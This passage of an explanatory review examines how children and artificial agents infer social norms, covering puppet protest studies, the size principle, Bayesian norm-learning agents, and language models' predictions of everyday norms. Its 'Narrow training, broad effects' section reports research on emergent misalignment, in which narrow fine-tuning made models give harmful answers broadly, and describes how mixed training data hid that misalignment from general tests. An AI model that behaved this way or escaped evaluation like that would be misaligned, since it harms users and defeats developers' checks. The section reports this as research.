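So three-year-olds seem to treat a game rule as a rule for "us", even when the group formed only minutes earlier. Since a norm may apply only to one group, a learner should count tolerated behaviour as evidence against a supposed rule only if the rule would have applied to the person doing it. Suppose a visitor to the care home sits in the armchair by the window and nobody minds. If the norm applies only to staff, a new care worker can't tell from this whether they may sit there.

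### Other reasons to object

In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) agree that children in these studies notice something wrong, but doubt that it must be a broken norm. They suggest that the children may instead be reacting to a puppet that doesn't do what it said it would, defending the experimenter's authority, or helping a puppet that can't manage the action.

The objection about the puppet's words applies to both of the 2008 experiments. Max said he would dax and then did something else, whereas in the control conditions he did what he had said. To test whether such a mismatch is enough to cause protest, Brandl and colleagues used toy figures to act out a scene at a pedestrian crossing for 37 children aged three to five. Nearly all of the children could state the rule about red and green lights.

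When a figure crossed on red, only five children commented, and only one of them used the language of rules. When a figure said it would cross the road but walked across a yard instead, about 40 per cent of the children commented, six of them with remarks such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!" The story format did not prevent children from protesting, since 15 of 32 other children made normative protests when the researchers acted out the daxing game with miniature puppets.

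This is good evidence that children can call an action "wrong" even when it breaks no rule of a game, although they may believe that people ought to do what they have announced. It also shows that children who don't protest may still know the rule, since nearly all of the children knew the rule about red lights and hardly any defended it.

However, a mismatch cannot explain the 2011 and 2012 results, because the puppets in those studies announced only that they now had the objects. It also does not explain the results of *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009). In that study, an ordinary action was a mistake in one place, where the objects belonged to a game, and acceptable in another. Three-year-olds used the location to tell the two apart.

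It is harder to rule out that children protest out of deference to adult authority. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, many children looked to the experimenter after the puppet's mistake and stepped in only when she ignored them, so they may have been enforcing her wishes. However, the stranger in the 2011 study asked nothing of anyone, and children protested about as much based on what he did. A confident adult may still seem to have more authority than a puzzled one. But a child who thinks Daxos must play the adult's way and Fendis need not is doing more than obeying an adult, and is close to having the idea of a group norm.

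A study of Turkish two- and three-year-olds by Bahar Tunçgenç and colleagues gives the critics some support on helping. In one condition the puppet could not perform the correct action, for instance because its hands were tied together. Children offered more help than usual, but they protested in normative language as often as when the puppet could have done it properly.

The study with Max and Henri, however, is evidence that the children's protests during the games were not offers of help. Each puppet also failed at practical tasks, such as getting a music box to play, and children corrected both equally often. If the protests during the games had been offers of help, Henri should have received as many as Max, but he received fewer. Most of the children who protested at Max's way of playing also criticised him or told on him, which suggests they were not trying to help him.

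All three objections are weakest for moral norms. In a study by Amrisha Vaish and colleagues, three-year-olds protested more when a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing than when it tore up a blank sheet. Brandl and colleagues list this study as free of all three problems. For game rules, which are closer to the arbitrary norms a newcomer has to learn, every experiment they review has at least one of the problems, so the case depends on combining several experiments.

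A deeper problem remains even if all three objections fail. A child may have learned what people usually do with the block, and be annoyed when someone does something else, without believing that anyone ought to do the usual thing. In Cecilia Heyes's account (*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, 2023), the child finds an unexpected action unpleasant, expects to miss out on approval or a warm feeling, and tries to restore the familiar action. "No!" and "must" are "pushy words" that the child has found effective in changing what others do. Heyes considers this more likely than real knowledge of a norm, because the children see one person do something once and nobody shows approval.

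In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (2019), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that children begin to correct people well before they typically talk about rules. This fits Heyes's account, but it also fits the researchers' own interpretation, that children have an early, wordless sense of how "we" do things.

The control conditions do not settle whether children protest because an action broke a rule or because they didn't expect it. Children saw the same movements equally often whether the adult was confident or improvising, so familiarity alone cannot explain why they protested more when the adult was confident. But a confident adult may create a stronger expectation, and children may simply expect Fendis to play differently. Almost any difference in protest can be redescribed as a difference in what children expected.

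Heyes suggests making the "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar, or rewarding children for one of them, to see which account better predicts the protests. Brandl and colleagues recommend looking at what children do before they protest. In their example, a girl must go to bed at eight. When her mother comes to turn off the light too early, the girl looks at the clock before protesting. She might have cried at bedtime anyway, but checking the clock suggests that she knows the rule and knows that it limits what her mother may do.

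Ingar Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies give only limited evidence of how children learn norms. In natural play, children adjust and negotiate how they play. This is a fair reason not to treat daxing as a model of all social life, but some norms in a care home, such as the order of a queue, are about as fixed as the rules of a game.

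On balance, the studies show that three-year-olds expect members of their own group to do things the way a knowledgeable adult did them, and try to get them to do so. It is less certain that the children also think other people in the group expect this.

### Rules that children make, and enforcement in other societies

Children can also treat something as a rule when no adult has shown it to them. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), a paper on sharing in the Congo Basin, notes that by age five children spontaneously create their own norms in new collaborative games. It adds that five-year-olds playing a competitive game protest against breaches that would benefit them, which counts against the idea that children object only to get what they want.

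In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (2014), Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello examined how children create rules for a game and pass them on. Children who enforce rules they made up themselves cannot be defending an adult's authority. But these children were about two years older than those in the daxing studies and may have understood much more.

Most of the three-year-olds in the protest studies came from German day-care centres. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, both small and large. Children learned the rules of a new sorting game and then watched another child play. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the other child sorted by the wrong rule than by the right one.

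Children in different societies intervened at different rates and in different ways. They varied in what they said when they protested and in how much they relied on gestures, facial expressions or handling the objects. A researcher who counted only sentences such as "You must do it like this" would therefore underestimate enforcement in places where children correct each other with their hands.

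Kanngiesser and colleagues conclude that enforcing conventions appears to be universal among humans and to emerge early. The evidence for universality is fairly good, although eight societies are a small sample. The evidence for early emergence is weaker because the youngest children studied were five. The researchers also taught the children the rules, so the study does not show that three-year-olds everywhere would infer a norm from a single action.

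### The cost of seeing rules everywhere

Seeing too many rules may be a sensible mistake for someone who knows very little about a group. Suppose a newcomer thinks that a rule exists with probability *p*. Following the rule costs *c*, such as the extra steps of a detour, whether or not the rule is real. Ignoring it costs *λ*, the price of a sanction, but only if the rule is real. If every breach draws a sanction, the newcomer does better on average by following the rule whenever

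$$p > \frac{c}{\lambda}.$$

If a reprimand is ten times as bad as the detour, the detour is worth taking even if the chance that the rule exists is only slightly above one in ten. A newcomer who acts this way will follow many rules that do not exist and still be better off. The advantage disappears when the supposed rule is a heavy burden to follow, or when the burdens of many such rules add up.

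Enforcing a doubtful rule carries a different risk. Butler and colleagues point out that a first, tentative objection does the child little harm if the child drops it when others disagree. A child who keeps insisting may face anything from a mild rebuke to exclusion by other children. In their experiment, normative protest had become rare by the later puppets, so the children seem to have given up fairly quickly. Giving up quickly limits the harm from the early mistake, and the objection may even be useful, because the child can learn from the other person's answer whether the rule is real.

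Puppet studies probably overstate how readily three-year-olds enforce a rule they have only guessed at. A puppet like Max doesn't retaliate, get annoyed or avoid the child afterwards, so children may object to him when they would hesitate to correct an older child or an unfamiliar adult.

A mistaken rule can also become a real one. In the eight-society study, the child who was sorting wrongly was more likely to adopt the observer's rule when the observer intervened. Suppose a new care worker sees a colleague carry a tray behind the television once, on a whim, and starts telling other newcomers that this is how staff do it here. If they believe her and begin to correct each other, the home will have a norm that nobody intended.

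## Generalising a rule from few examples

A learner who has decided that there is a rule still has to work out what it covers. Suppose a new care worker sits down in the common room with a mug of tea and a colleague tells her off. The rule might cover tea, all hot drinks, or anything to eat or drink. A second reprimand for tea would fit all three. But if she kept hearing reprimands for hot drinks and never one for a biscuit, she would probably start to think that biscuits were allowed. Cognitive scientists explain this kind of inference with a result from probability theory called the size principle.

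### The size principle

Suppose the breaches a learner hears about are random draws from everything the rule forbids. A rule that forbids few things then gives each of them a higher probability of turning up. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, state the principle for the meanings of words, but it applies equally to rules. If all *n* examples fit a rule, then

$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{rule}) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size of rule}}\right)^n$$

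where the size is the number of different things the rule covers. If even one example does not fit, the probability is zero.

Suppose the narrow rule in the common room forbids four things: tea, coffee, cocoa and hot milk. The broad rule also forbids juice, biscuits, fruit and sandwiches, eight things in all. The newcomer hears three reprimands, for tea, coffee and cocoa. The probability of these three is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the broad one. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, so if she began with even odds, its probability is now 8/9, or about 0.89. After one reprimand the odds were only 2 to 1, and after ten for hot drinks they would be 1,024 to 1. But one reprimand for a biscuit would eliminate the narrow rule, however many for hot drinks came before it.

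The calculation depends on how the examples reached the learner. If staff in this home only ever bring hot drinks into the common room, every reprimand will be for a hot drink under either rule, so the odds stay even. To find out whether the rule covers biscuits, she would have to see whether someone eating one is reprimanded.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle on 36 children aged three and four. Some children saw one toy, such as a terrier, and heard its name, "fep", three times. Others saw three similar toys, such as three terriers, and heard the word once for each. The experimenter then held up other toys and asked whether each was a fep. After one example, children extended the word to other members of the same everyday category, such as other kinds of dog, 40 per cent of the time. After three similar examples, they did so 6 per cent of the time. Both groups had heard the word equally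 often, so the children seem to have responded to the number of examples rather than to repetition of the word.

However, the principle may not have caused this narrowing. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found that several similar examples led to a narrower meaning only when people saw them all at once. This held with six examples as well as three. They attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison. Seeing three terriers together makes it obvious what terriers have in common. Breaches of a norm rarely happen side by side, so if Spencer and colleagues are right, a newcomer who hears three reprimands over three weeks may narrow the rule much less than the formula predicts.

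The size principle also cannot work alone. The smallest rule that fits any set of examples forbids only those acts, so a learner with no other expectations would never generalise. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, learners need a prior that gives most of its weight to a fairly small number of sensible candidates. Such a prior would favour "no hot drinks" over "no tea, coffee or cocoa, but hot milk is fine".

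### Rules against doing and rules against allowing

Many rules forbid people to cause something but not to let it happen. A care worker who switches off the television during a programme has broken a rule of the common room. One who notices that it is about to switch itself off, and does nothing, probably hasn't. Nobody explains this difference to newcomers, and some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that it comes from an innate moral grammar. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed that people could learn the difference through the size principle.

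*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments in which participants read examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants did not count failing to prevent it as a breach. They counted it only when the examples included such failures. The size principle predicts this because it favours the narrower of two rules that fit the examples, and a rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it.

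*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with dice. A friend picks one die from a set with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than six. Any die in the set could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the best guess. It is about 460 times as likely to produce them as the ten-sided die, since (10/6)¹² ≈ 460, but only about 6 times as likely as a seven-sided die. Similarly, a rule that is slightly too broad is much harder to dismiss from a few examples than one that is far too broad.

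Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the 2016 study needed only one intentional breach to infer a rule against causing the outcome. If cases of allowing are as numerous as cases of doing, one example favours this rule over a broader one that also forbids allowing the outcome by just 2 to 1, so it should have little effect by itself. The participants must already have expected most rules to be of the narrower kind.

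Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation too, from the many such rules they have already encountered. They call it an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules in general are like. In their experiments, participants who had just learned three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome were more likely to expect the same of a new rule, and learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. In another experiment, participants who read about laws that punish accidents became more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. Adults' expectations about rules are therefore easy to shift, but these experiments don't show how children first acquire them.

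*Learning social rules* objects that someone who understands what a rule is for can extend it to cases that no example covered. If the kitchen door must stay shut because residents have burned themselves on the stove, a care worker who finds it open and walks past has also done wrong. May similarly notes that everyday life is full of wrongs of omission, such as unpaid debts and unanswered emails, which a theory of moral learning also has to explain. The objection has little force for arbitrary rules, which have no purpose of this kind, so sticking closely to the examples makes sense for them.

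### Whom a rule binds

Rules also differ in how many people they apply to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use statistics to infer this. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants, most often divided into two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule, and whether a visitor wearing one was.

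The researchers varied the size of the four offenders' group. If the rule applies to everyone and this group makes up 80 per cent of the island's population, four random offenders will all come from it about 41 per cent of the time. If it makes up 20 per cent, this will happen only once in 625 times, so the learner should suspect that the rule is for that group alone. Adults applied the rule to the other group 28 per cent of the time when the offenders came from the small group, 39 per cent when the groups were equal in size and 48 per cent when the offenders came from the large one.

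Other psychologists have proposed that merely noticing two groups leads people to assume that norms stop at the boundary between them. This proposal cannot explain these differences, because the groups' clothing was the same in every condition and only their sizes changed.

However, the adults responded much less strongly than the formula predicts. A learner who started with even odds would have applied the rule to the other group with probabilities of about 0.2, 6 and 29 per cent. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out expecting rules to apply to everyone, but this cannot be the whole explanation. To end up at 28 per cent in the small-group condition, adults would have needed starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone. With those odds, nearly all should have applied the rule to everyone in the large-group condition, but fewer than half did. If the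 percentages reflect how strongly people believed in the broader rule, the adults gave four examples less weight than a single random draw deserves. They may have doubted that the examples were random, since an experimenter had picked them.

Partington and colleagues then ran the small-group and large-group conditions over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight. Each child played two rounds, for a total of 240. The table shows the number of rounds in which children applied the rule to each set of people. It leaves out the 52 rounds in which the child did not apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the offenders' own group.

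| The rule applies to | Ages 5–6, small group | Ages 5–6, large group | Ages 7–8, small group | Ages 7–8, large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offenders' group only | 4 of 47 | 7 of 45 | 17 of 51 | 8 of 45 |
| That group and one other individual | 14 of 47 | 12 of 45 | 22 of 51 | 12 of 45 |
| Everyone | 29 of 47 | 26 of 45 | 12 of 51 | 25 of 45 |

The older children took the size of the group into account, much as the adults did. The younger ones mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions.

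### Why so late?

Seven seems late for this, given that three-year-olds will infer a norm from one deliberate action. A general inability to use statistics does not explain the delay, because three- and four-year-olds narrowed the meaning of "fep". Partington and colleagues also describe an experiment in which children of that age watched someone pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles and inferred that the person liked blue flowers.

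One reason is that the tasks require different judgements. A three-year-old who protests when a puppet plays wrongly needs to believe that there is a right way to play. In the island task, children have to work out where a rule stops, and a child can be sure that a rule exists but have only a vague idea of its limits. The younger children may also have been so confident that rules are for everyone that four examples could not change their minds. The children's answers give this some support. When the experimenter asked "What is the rule?", 45 per cent of the clear answers in the small-group condition named a rule for one group, compared with 31 per cent in the large-group condition. The researchers report that even the younger children's answers varied in this way, although the tendency grew with age. The instructions may also have encouraged broad answers, because the experimenter spoke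 of the island's rules.

The three-year-old "Daxos" described earlier did limit a game's rules to their own group, but they belonged to that group, wore its bracelet and met an outsider from far away. The children in the island study watched two unfamiliar groups who lived together and differed only in name and appearance. Partington and colleagues suggest that children may need to know more about what makes groups distinct before they expect the groups to have separate norms. It would therefore be a mistake to treat seven as the age when children begin to learn norms from statistics.

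The size principle has opposite effects on breaches and on approved actions. On the island, children saw breaches, which favour the rule that forbids least. In the protest studies, children saw an adult do something correctly, which favours the rule that permits least. Suppose one rule allows eight ways of handling a toy and another allows only one. If the adult picks at random among the permitted ways, a single demonstration favours the strict rule by 8 to 1. A three-year-old who concludes "it has to go like this" after one demonstration might then be making a reasonable inference rather than an overeager one. This is a conjecture, since the protest studies did not vary how many ways of playing were available. But artificial agents that learn norms by watching others comply make much the same mistake as three-year-olds.

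### Artificial agents that infer norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built such agents in a simulated world where everyone wants apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". They generated 68 possible norms for this world. Some are prohibitions, such as not entering a square with apples on someone else's land. Others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

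The learner uses inverse planning, but infers norms instead of goals. It assumes that other agents want apples, works out how they would act with and without a given norm, and updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule. The evidence comes mainly from agents that pass up something they would otherwise take. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent standing beside a neighbour's apple would walk past it with probability 0.9 if a norm forbade taking it and 0.2 if none did. Each time an agent walks past, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 4.5. A learner that first gave the norm a probability of 0.05 would raise it to 0.19 after one such event, 0.52 after two and 0.96 after four.

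Any combination of the 68 possible norms could be in force, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities. To make the problem manageable, the learner updates its belief about each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one in force.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms. Within 300 steps, the learner had become confident of most of them, whereas agents that learn by trial and error from sanctions have needed millions of steps. The main exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed. A human observer would probably have noticed that the farmers were trying to pay.

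The learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. On average it found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. With more time it found more real norms, but a growing share of those it accepted were false. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. Agents never did this, but only because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. Behaviour that fits a norm about dirt above 30 per cent will often also fit one about dirt above 40 per cent, and a learner that assesses each norm separately cannot detect that one makes the other redundant.

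In another experiment, agents died and novices replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600, partly because each role had only one or two agents to learn from. The researchers also put three learners together with no norms to copy. The learners tried out possible norms, took each other's behaviour as evidence and settled on a shared set, much of it arbitrary, without anyone punishing those who ignored a norm.

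These results show that statistical learning can work quickly when a learner has a good model of its world. They are less informative about where such a model comes from. The researchers wrote the list of possible norms, and the learner assumed from the start that the others shared a set of norms and knew what they were. A fixed penalty for breaking any norm it believed existed also gave it a built-in motive to comply.

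### Specialised psychology or general learning

Researchers have long disagreed about where people get their motive for complying with norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued in 2006 that humans have psychological mechanisms specifically for norms, which pick up the rules of the surrounding group and make people want to follow and enforce them for their own sake. Michael Tomasello puts more weight on shared intentionality, the capacity to pursue goals together and to think as a "we". Cecilia Heyes, who explains preschoolers' protests without assuming that they know a norm, thinks that general learning can largely explain why people follow norms. In her view, any specialised ways of thinking about norms are "cognitive gadgets", which people acquire from their culture rather than inherit genetically.

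The experiments on breadth support the view that people learn the content of rules through general learning. The same calculation applies to terriers, ribbons and ways of doing harm, and a few examples can change what people expect of a new rule. But the size principle only helps a learner choose between candidate rules. A learner must be able to tell doing from allowing before any statistics can favour one over the other, and supporters of an innate moral grammar can reply that this ability is innate. Evidence that people could learn a distinction from examples also does not show that children learn it that way.

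The evidence on motivation, by contrast, favours Sripada and Stich, though not decisively. In the experiments in *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), between 55 and 70 per cent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule that cost them something, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. But the participants were English speakers recruited online who had been rewarded for obedience for years, so Heyes could say that they were following a well-learned habit.

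Shaun Nichols takes a position in between. His book *Rational Rules* explains how people use general-purpose learning to acquire norms, as well as the belief that anything not prohibited is permitted. But according to May, Nichols also holds that reward and punishment alone cannot account for moral judgement, because humans represent rules and follow them. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, since learning a rule and wanting to follow it may well have different origins.

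The dispute matters for machines. If Sripada and Stich are right, a system could learn every norm of the care home from its residents' behaviour and still have no inclination to follow or enforce them, so its developers would have to supply that inclination. If Tomasello is right, a robot would also need to be able to take part in joint activities as a partner. Heyes's view is more encouraging for developers, because it implies that a general learner could come to follow and enforce norms with the right experience, including other people's approval and corrections. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think that motivation is less of a problem for machines, since designers can often build in a motivation to comply.

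A machine might also arrive at norms in a way that no human does. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that researchers would miss such norms if they looked only for human-like psychology in AI systems. It recommends looking first at how groups of agents behave and then asking what produces the behaviour. May suggests that AI could help settle how humans learn moral rules, because a system that failed to learn them under a child's conditions might count against Nichols's account. This would be weak evidence, because learners with different expectations reach different conclusions under the size principle, and the machine might have failed only because it began with the wrong expectations.

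### Narrow training, broad effects

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, the desire to comply is a number set in the program. Developers of language models have no such number to set, so they have to shape a model's behaviour through training, and the effects sometimes spread far beyond the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which the only bad behaviour was giving code with security flaws. Afterwards the models also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did.

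*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code requested for a legitimate educational purpose. If the models had learned only to write flawed code, the educational framing should have made no difference, so the reason for the code evidently mattered.

Later work has reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

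This looks like the opposite of the size principle because fine-tuning does not treat the examples as random draws from everything the model should do. A learner that did would be almost certain, after thousands of examples about code, that the lesson was only about code. In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the answer to each request, and the requests are given. A habit of writing bad code and a habit of behaving badly in general predict the flawed code equally well, so the fact that every request was about code is not evidence for the narrower habit. Similarly, reprimands for tea reveal nothing about biscuits in a home where nobody brings biscuits.

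Something else must therefore determine whether a model learns the narrow habit or the broad one. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the training process to find. This ease acts much like a prior, and it would also explain why developers cannot count on more examples of the same kind to keep the lesson narrow. The same group had earlier found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction.

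What a model has already learned also affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread broadly but unevenly across questions. They could predict some of this unevenness from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* explains the spread differently, proposing that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, because a model may most easily fall back on behaviour it learned before the safety training.

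"Broad misalignment" may also be too simple a description. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 combinations of model and training dataset. The usual score, based on the same eight questions, was a good guide to how much a model's behaviour had changed overall. But it left 40.5 per cent of the variation in the pattern of behaviour unexplained, so two models with similar scores could have gone wrong in different ways.

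The model resembles children mainly in that the reason for an action affects what it learns from the action. In the original lamp experiment, infants copied the head touch less when the adult's hands were occupied holding a blanket, which explained why she used her head. Similarly, an educational purpose explains why someone would write insecure code, so the code no longer suggests anything else about the writer. It is less clear whether the model does anything like inferring an intention. It may only have associated unexplained insecure code with text in which people behave badly.

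The two cases differ in other respects. A three-year-old needs one demonstration and applies the rule to the same toys and the same game. The language models needed a whole training set, and what they learned spread from code to unrelated subjects, which is closer to forming an impression of someone's character than to learning a norm. The three-year-old also corrects other people, whereas these experiments measured only the model's own behaviour. Because training changed the model's weights, the experiments reveal little about how a model would pick up a custom from events in its context.

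A developer fine-tuning a robot on the customs of one home might add ordinary examples from elsewhere to stop it from applying those customs too widely, but this may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing ordinary examples into harmful training data hid the resulting misalignment from general tests. The misalignment still appeared when a request resembled the harmful examples.

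## Knowing familiar norms and acting on them

A robot fine-tuned on the customs of one care home has already learned a great deal from pretraining about how people behave elsewhere. Current models can predict familiar norms very well but are much less reliable at acting on those norms when nobody mentions them.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 ordinary behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 American adults, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, and took the mean of its estimates.

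The researchers measured how far GPT-4.5's estimates and each person's own ratings were from the true average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer than any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the human ratings, it still came closer than 553 people. Three later models did nearly as well.

| Model | Average error, in points | People it beat | People it beat with whole-number estimates |
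|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

However, the models predicted an average rating, while the people rated how appropriate they themselves found each behaviour. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair, because a person who rates appropriateness is mainly reporting a shared standard rather than a personal taste. This is partly right, since someone who hates hymns can still say that singing in church is appropriate. But people also disagree about what is acceptable, and one person may rate a behaviour 7 while another rates it 9.

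A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of the average was 0.32. If the ratings followed a bell curve, their standard deviation and their average distance from the mean would be about

$$0.32 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 2.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.0 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.6.$$

People who gave their own opinions would therefore miss the average by about 1.6 points even if they all knew it exactly. The models' errors of less than one point are impressive, but they do not show that people would do worse at the same task. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to predict the average too, which Strimling and colleagues suggest for future work.

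The models also made some large mistakes. People gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted too low, while GPT-5 was 1.62 points too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models with low predictions interpreted this as reading a private book, while people thought of prayers and hymns. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema two to three points lower than people did. The word sounds negative, but mumbling may be the politest way to speak during a film. All four also rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels make it seem so.

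When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to do the same, and their errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. The researchers think this may reflect a limit on what anyone can learn about social life from text. A simpler possibility is that the companies trained their models on much of the same text. Chance variation in the human averages would also push every model's error in the same direction, but with about 40 raters per scenario it can explain only a little of the correlation. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses a second model to check the first one's social judgement will miss some of its mistakes.

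The study is good evidence that a model can acquire detailed knowledge of norms without riding a bus or feeling embarrassed on one. It is weaker evidence that text alone is enough, because developers also train such models on people's judgements of their answers. The study covers only American norms. Its scenarios extend a study published in 1974, so the models' training data may have included some of the earlier results. The models only had to answer questions, so the study doesn't show what they would do when following a norm interfered with a task.

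### Completing a pattern or passing on a culture

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people follow norms by predicting. The group, based mainly at Google DeepMind, set out an earlier version in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They treat a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. The actor considers what kind of situation this is and what kind of person they are, predicts what such a person would do, and then does it. If people do work this way, good prediction would be most of what a norm-follower needs.

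In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation of the story is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would also steer her away from the apple, and would apply on many more occasions than Bob's request. But she doesn't need to remember not to eat the plate, because that knowledge is already part of the network that makes the predictions.

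Leibo and colleagues use the same division to explain two kinds of norm. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, and these norms affect behaviour when someone recalls them. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are hard to state. Repetition builds them into the network, much as training builds patterns into a model's weights, and people then follow them without thinking. In their account, sanctions are information that makes some actions more likely continuations than others, unlike the cost *λ* in the newcomer's problem. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what prime ministers should not do, even though the prime minister suffers no penalty.

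The theory is attractive mainly because it does not need a fixed list of what each person wants, as economists' models of norms usually do. Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words much as language models do. They also describe expert bow makers among the Hadza people who did not know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow. Most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way", as one would expect if they were continuing a pattern rather than calculating its benefits.

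None of this establishes that people and models follow norms by the same mechanism, because similar behaviour can have different causes, as the maze experiments showed. The evidence about predicting words mostly concerns how people understand language, and choosing how to behave may work differently. The theory is also flexible, because one can describe almost any action as continuing some pattern. Leibo and colleagues begin with adults who already know their culture and largely set aside how children learn it. They only conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms.

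Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, saw less resemblance between models and people. They compared language models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass on what people already know. In their view, children are also very good at copying others, but they can find things out for themselves by acting on the world and seeing what happens.

They tested this with everyday objects. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot could replace the sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. The language models were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing a useful substitute. In other experiments, four-year-olds worked out which blocks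 made an unfamiliar machine light up, while models given descriptions of what the children had seen did poorly.

These models dated from 2023 or earlier, and AI systems have since made original discoveries, so the results don't show what the best ones can do now. The distinction still helps in thinking about norms. Where a group's norms are already in writing, passing on what people know is enough. But learning one common room's unwritten customs is more like working out the machine than recalling that lids go with coffee. The same difficulty arises for models with norms absent from their training data, such as the invented ones that Li and colleagues use.

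### When the request leaves the norm out

People rarely mention familiar norms when they ask for something. A nurse who asks a care worker to fetch a book from the lounge does not add that the worker shouldn't push past residents or take a book out of someone's hands. *NormAct* tests whether AI models apply such norms without being told to. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes of tasks such as crossing a road, joining a queue and using shared objects. Each model saw each scene from a first-person view and wrote a plan of action. The request stated only the goal, but the picture showed everything that made a norm relevant.

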